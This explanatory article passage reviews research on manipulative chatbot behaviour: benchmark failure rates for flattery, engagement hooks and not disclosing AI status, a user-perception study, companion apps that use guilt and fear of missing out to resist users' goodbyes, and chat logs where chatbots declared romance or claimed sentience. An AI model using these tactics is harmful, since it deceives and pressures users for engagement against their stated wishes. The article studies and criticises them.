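| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 34% |
| GPT-4o | About 40% |

These failure rates come from messages chosen because older models had failed on them, so they overstate how often the behaviors occur in everyday use. They also combine all nine behaviors. The most common failures across the 26 models were not saying the chatbot was an AI when someone seemed to think it was a person, offering the chatbot as a substitute for human company, and flattery. If hooks hypothetically made up a tenth of the checks, a model that always used them would have a total failure rate only 10 points higher than one that never did, all else equal. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether Claude uses more hooks than Grok.

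The definition of a hook also includes useful offers, since the user did not ask for those either. Because the researchers looked for casual chat, the benchmark contains little of the practical work in which chatbots offer to reformat a table or draft another email.

Its general finding that models have improved is fairly solid. The opening messages became public in May, so companies could have trained newer models on them. But Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations that they had kept private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, failing 20.1 and 24.0 percent of the checks. Using a judge from OpenAI or Google instead of Claude hardly changed the ranking on the opening messages.

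### What people notice

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each saw 11 pairs of answers, with a dark pattern in only one answer of each pair, and said whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Nearly everyone noticed unrequested product recommendations. Only 19 of the 34 noticed "interaction padding", which the researchers define as excessive length or too many follow-up questions.

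The padded answer was a long explanation of a simple programming bug, so the result is more about length than about offers to continue. One participant called the answer "pointless", while others took its length as a sign of thoroughness. People probably notice less in everyday use, when nobody asks them after each answer whether they feel manipulated.

The study's overall figures also conflict. It reports that participants recognized the dark pattern in 82.9 percent of all comparisons, but also that they recognized an average of about 7.5 out of 11, or 68 percent. When they recognized one, they still preferred the manipulative answer about 18 percent of the time, often because they found it comforting or convenient.

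Some of the answers that the researchers wrote as examples of good behavior also end with an offer. One explains which light is best for sleep, then offers to help set up the user's smart lights. Another urges someone who has stopped taking medication to see a doctor, then offers to help them prepare for that conversation. The researchers evidently thought, correctly, that a relevant offer is not manipulative.

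### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try much harder to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and others studied how such apps, including Replika and Character.AI, respond when a user says goodbye. According to a summary by Joshi and colleagues, the chatbots used tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out to continue the conversation in 37 percent of cases. Some implied that the user was neglecting them. The CDT report shows a companion from another app begging the user not to "leave cruelly".

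De Freitas and his co-authors then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one, people chatted with an AI companion and said goodbye, and it replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative ones. The manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That can still be a small number of messages, because few people keep writing after they have said goodbye. If they normally send one message for every five goodbyes (an invented rate), 14 times as many is still fewer than three messages per goodbye.

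The experiments suggest that people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some apparently wanted to know what the chatbot was hinting at, and others to tell it off. The hints work much like ChatGPT's teasers, except that they appear after the user has tried to leave.

In a final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions. A company that measured only session length would keep these farewells, but it might drop them if it also measured retention. However, participants were only stating their intentions, and people who feel attached to a companion may complain about it and come back anyway.

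This is a dark pattern by any of the usual definitions, because the user has clearly said what they want, the chatbot pressures them to do something else, and the company benefits from the extra time they spend.

### Do these behaviors make conversations longer?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for behaviors associated with long conversations. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. A language model labeled the 391,562 messages in these logs with 28 codes for behaviors such as declaring romantic interest or, for the chatbot, claiming to be sentient.

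The researchers compared each message's codes with the number of messages that followed it. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Claims of sentience were also associated with considerably longer conversations.

It is tempting to conclude that the chatbots kept people talking by declaring their love, but Moore and colleagues say clearly that they found only correlations. There are several other ways to get this result:

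- Someone who is in love with a chatbot will both write romantic messages and stay longer. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages, so the user may often have started it.
- Long conversations may wear down a model's safeguards, in which case length causes the behavior.
- The analysis adjusts for how far through the conversation a message comes. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, compared with 50 in a conversation half as long. But it also has twice as many before it, and it can't have caused those.

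The 19 people also volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm. For one code, which covers chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the model's labels agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance.

None of the 28 codes covers closing offers or teasers, so the study can't show whether those prolong conversations either. OpenAI could find out with an A/B test that removes them for a random group of users. That group would almost certainly send fewer messages. To learn whether those users had lost anything, OpenAI would also have to ask both groups whether they got what they came for.
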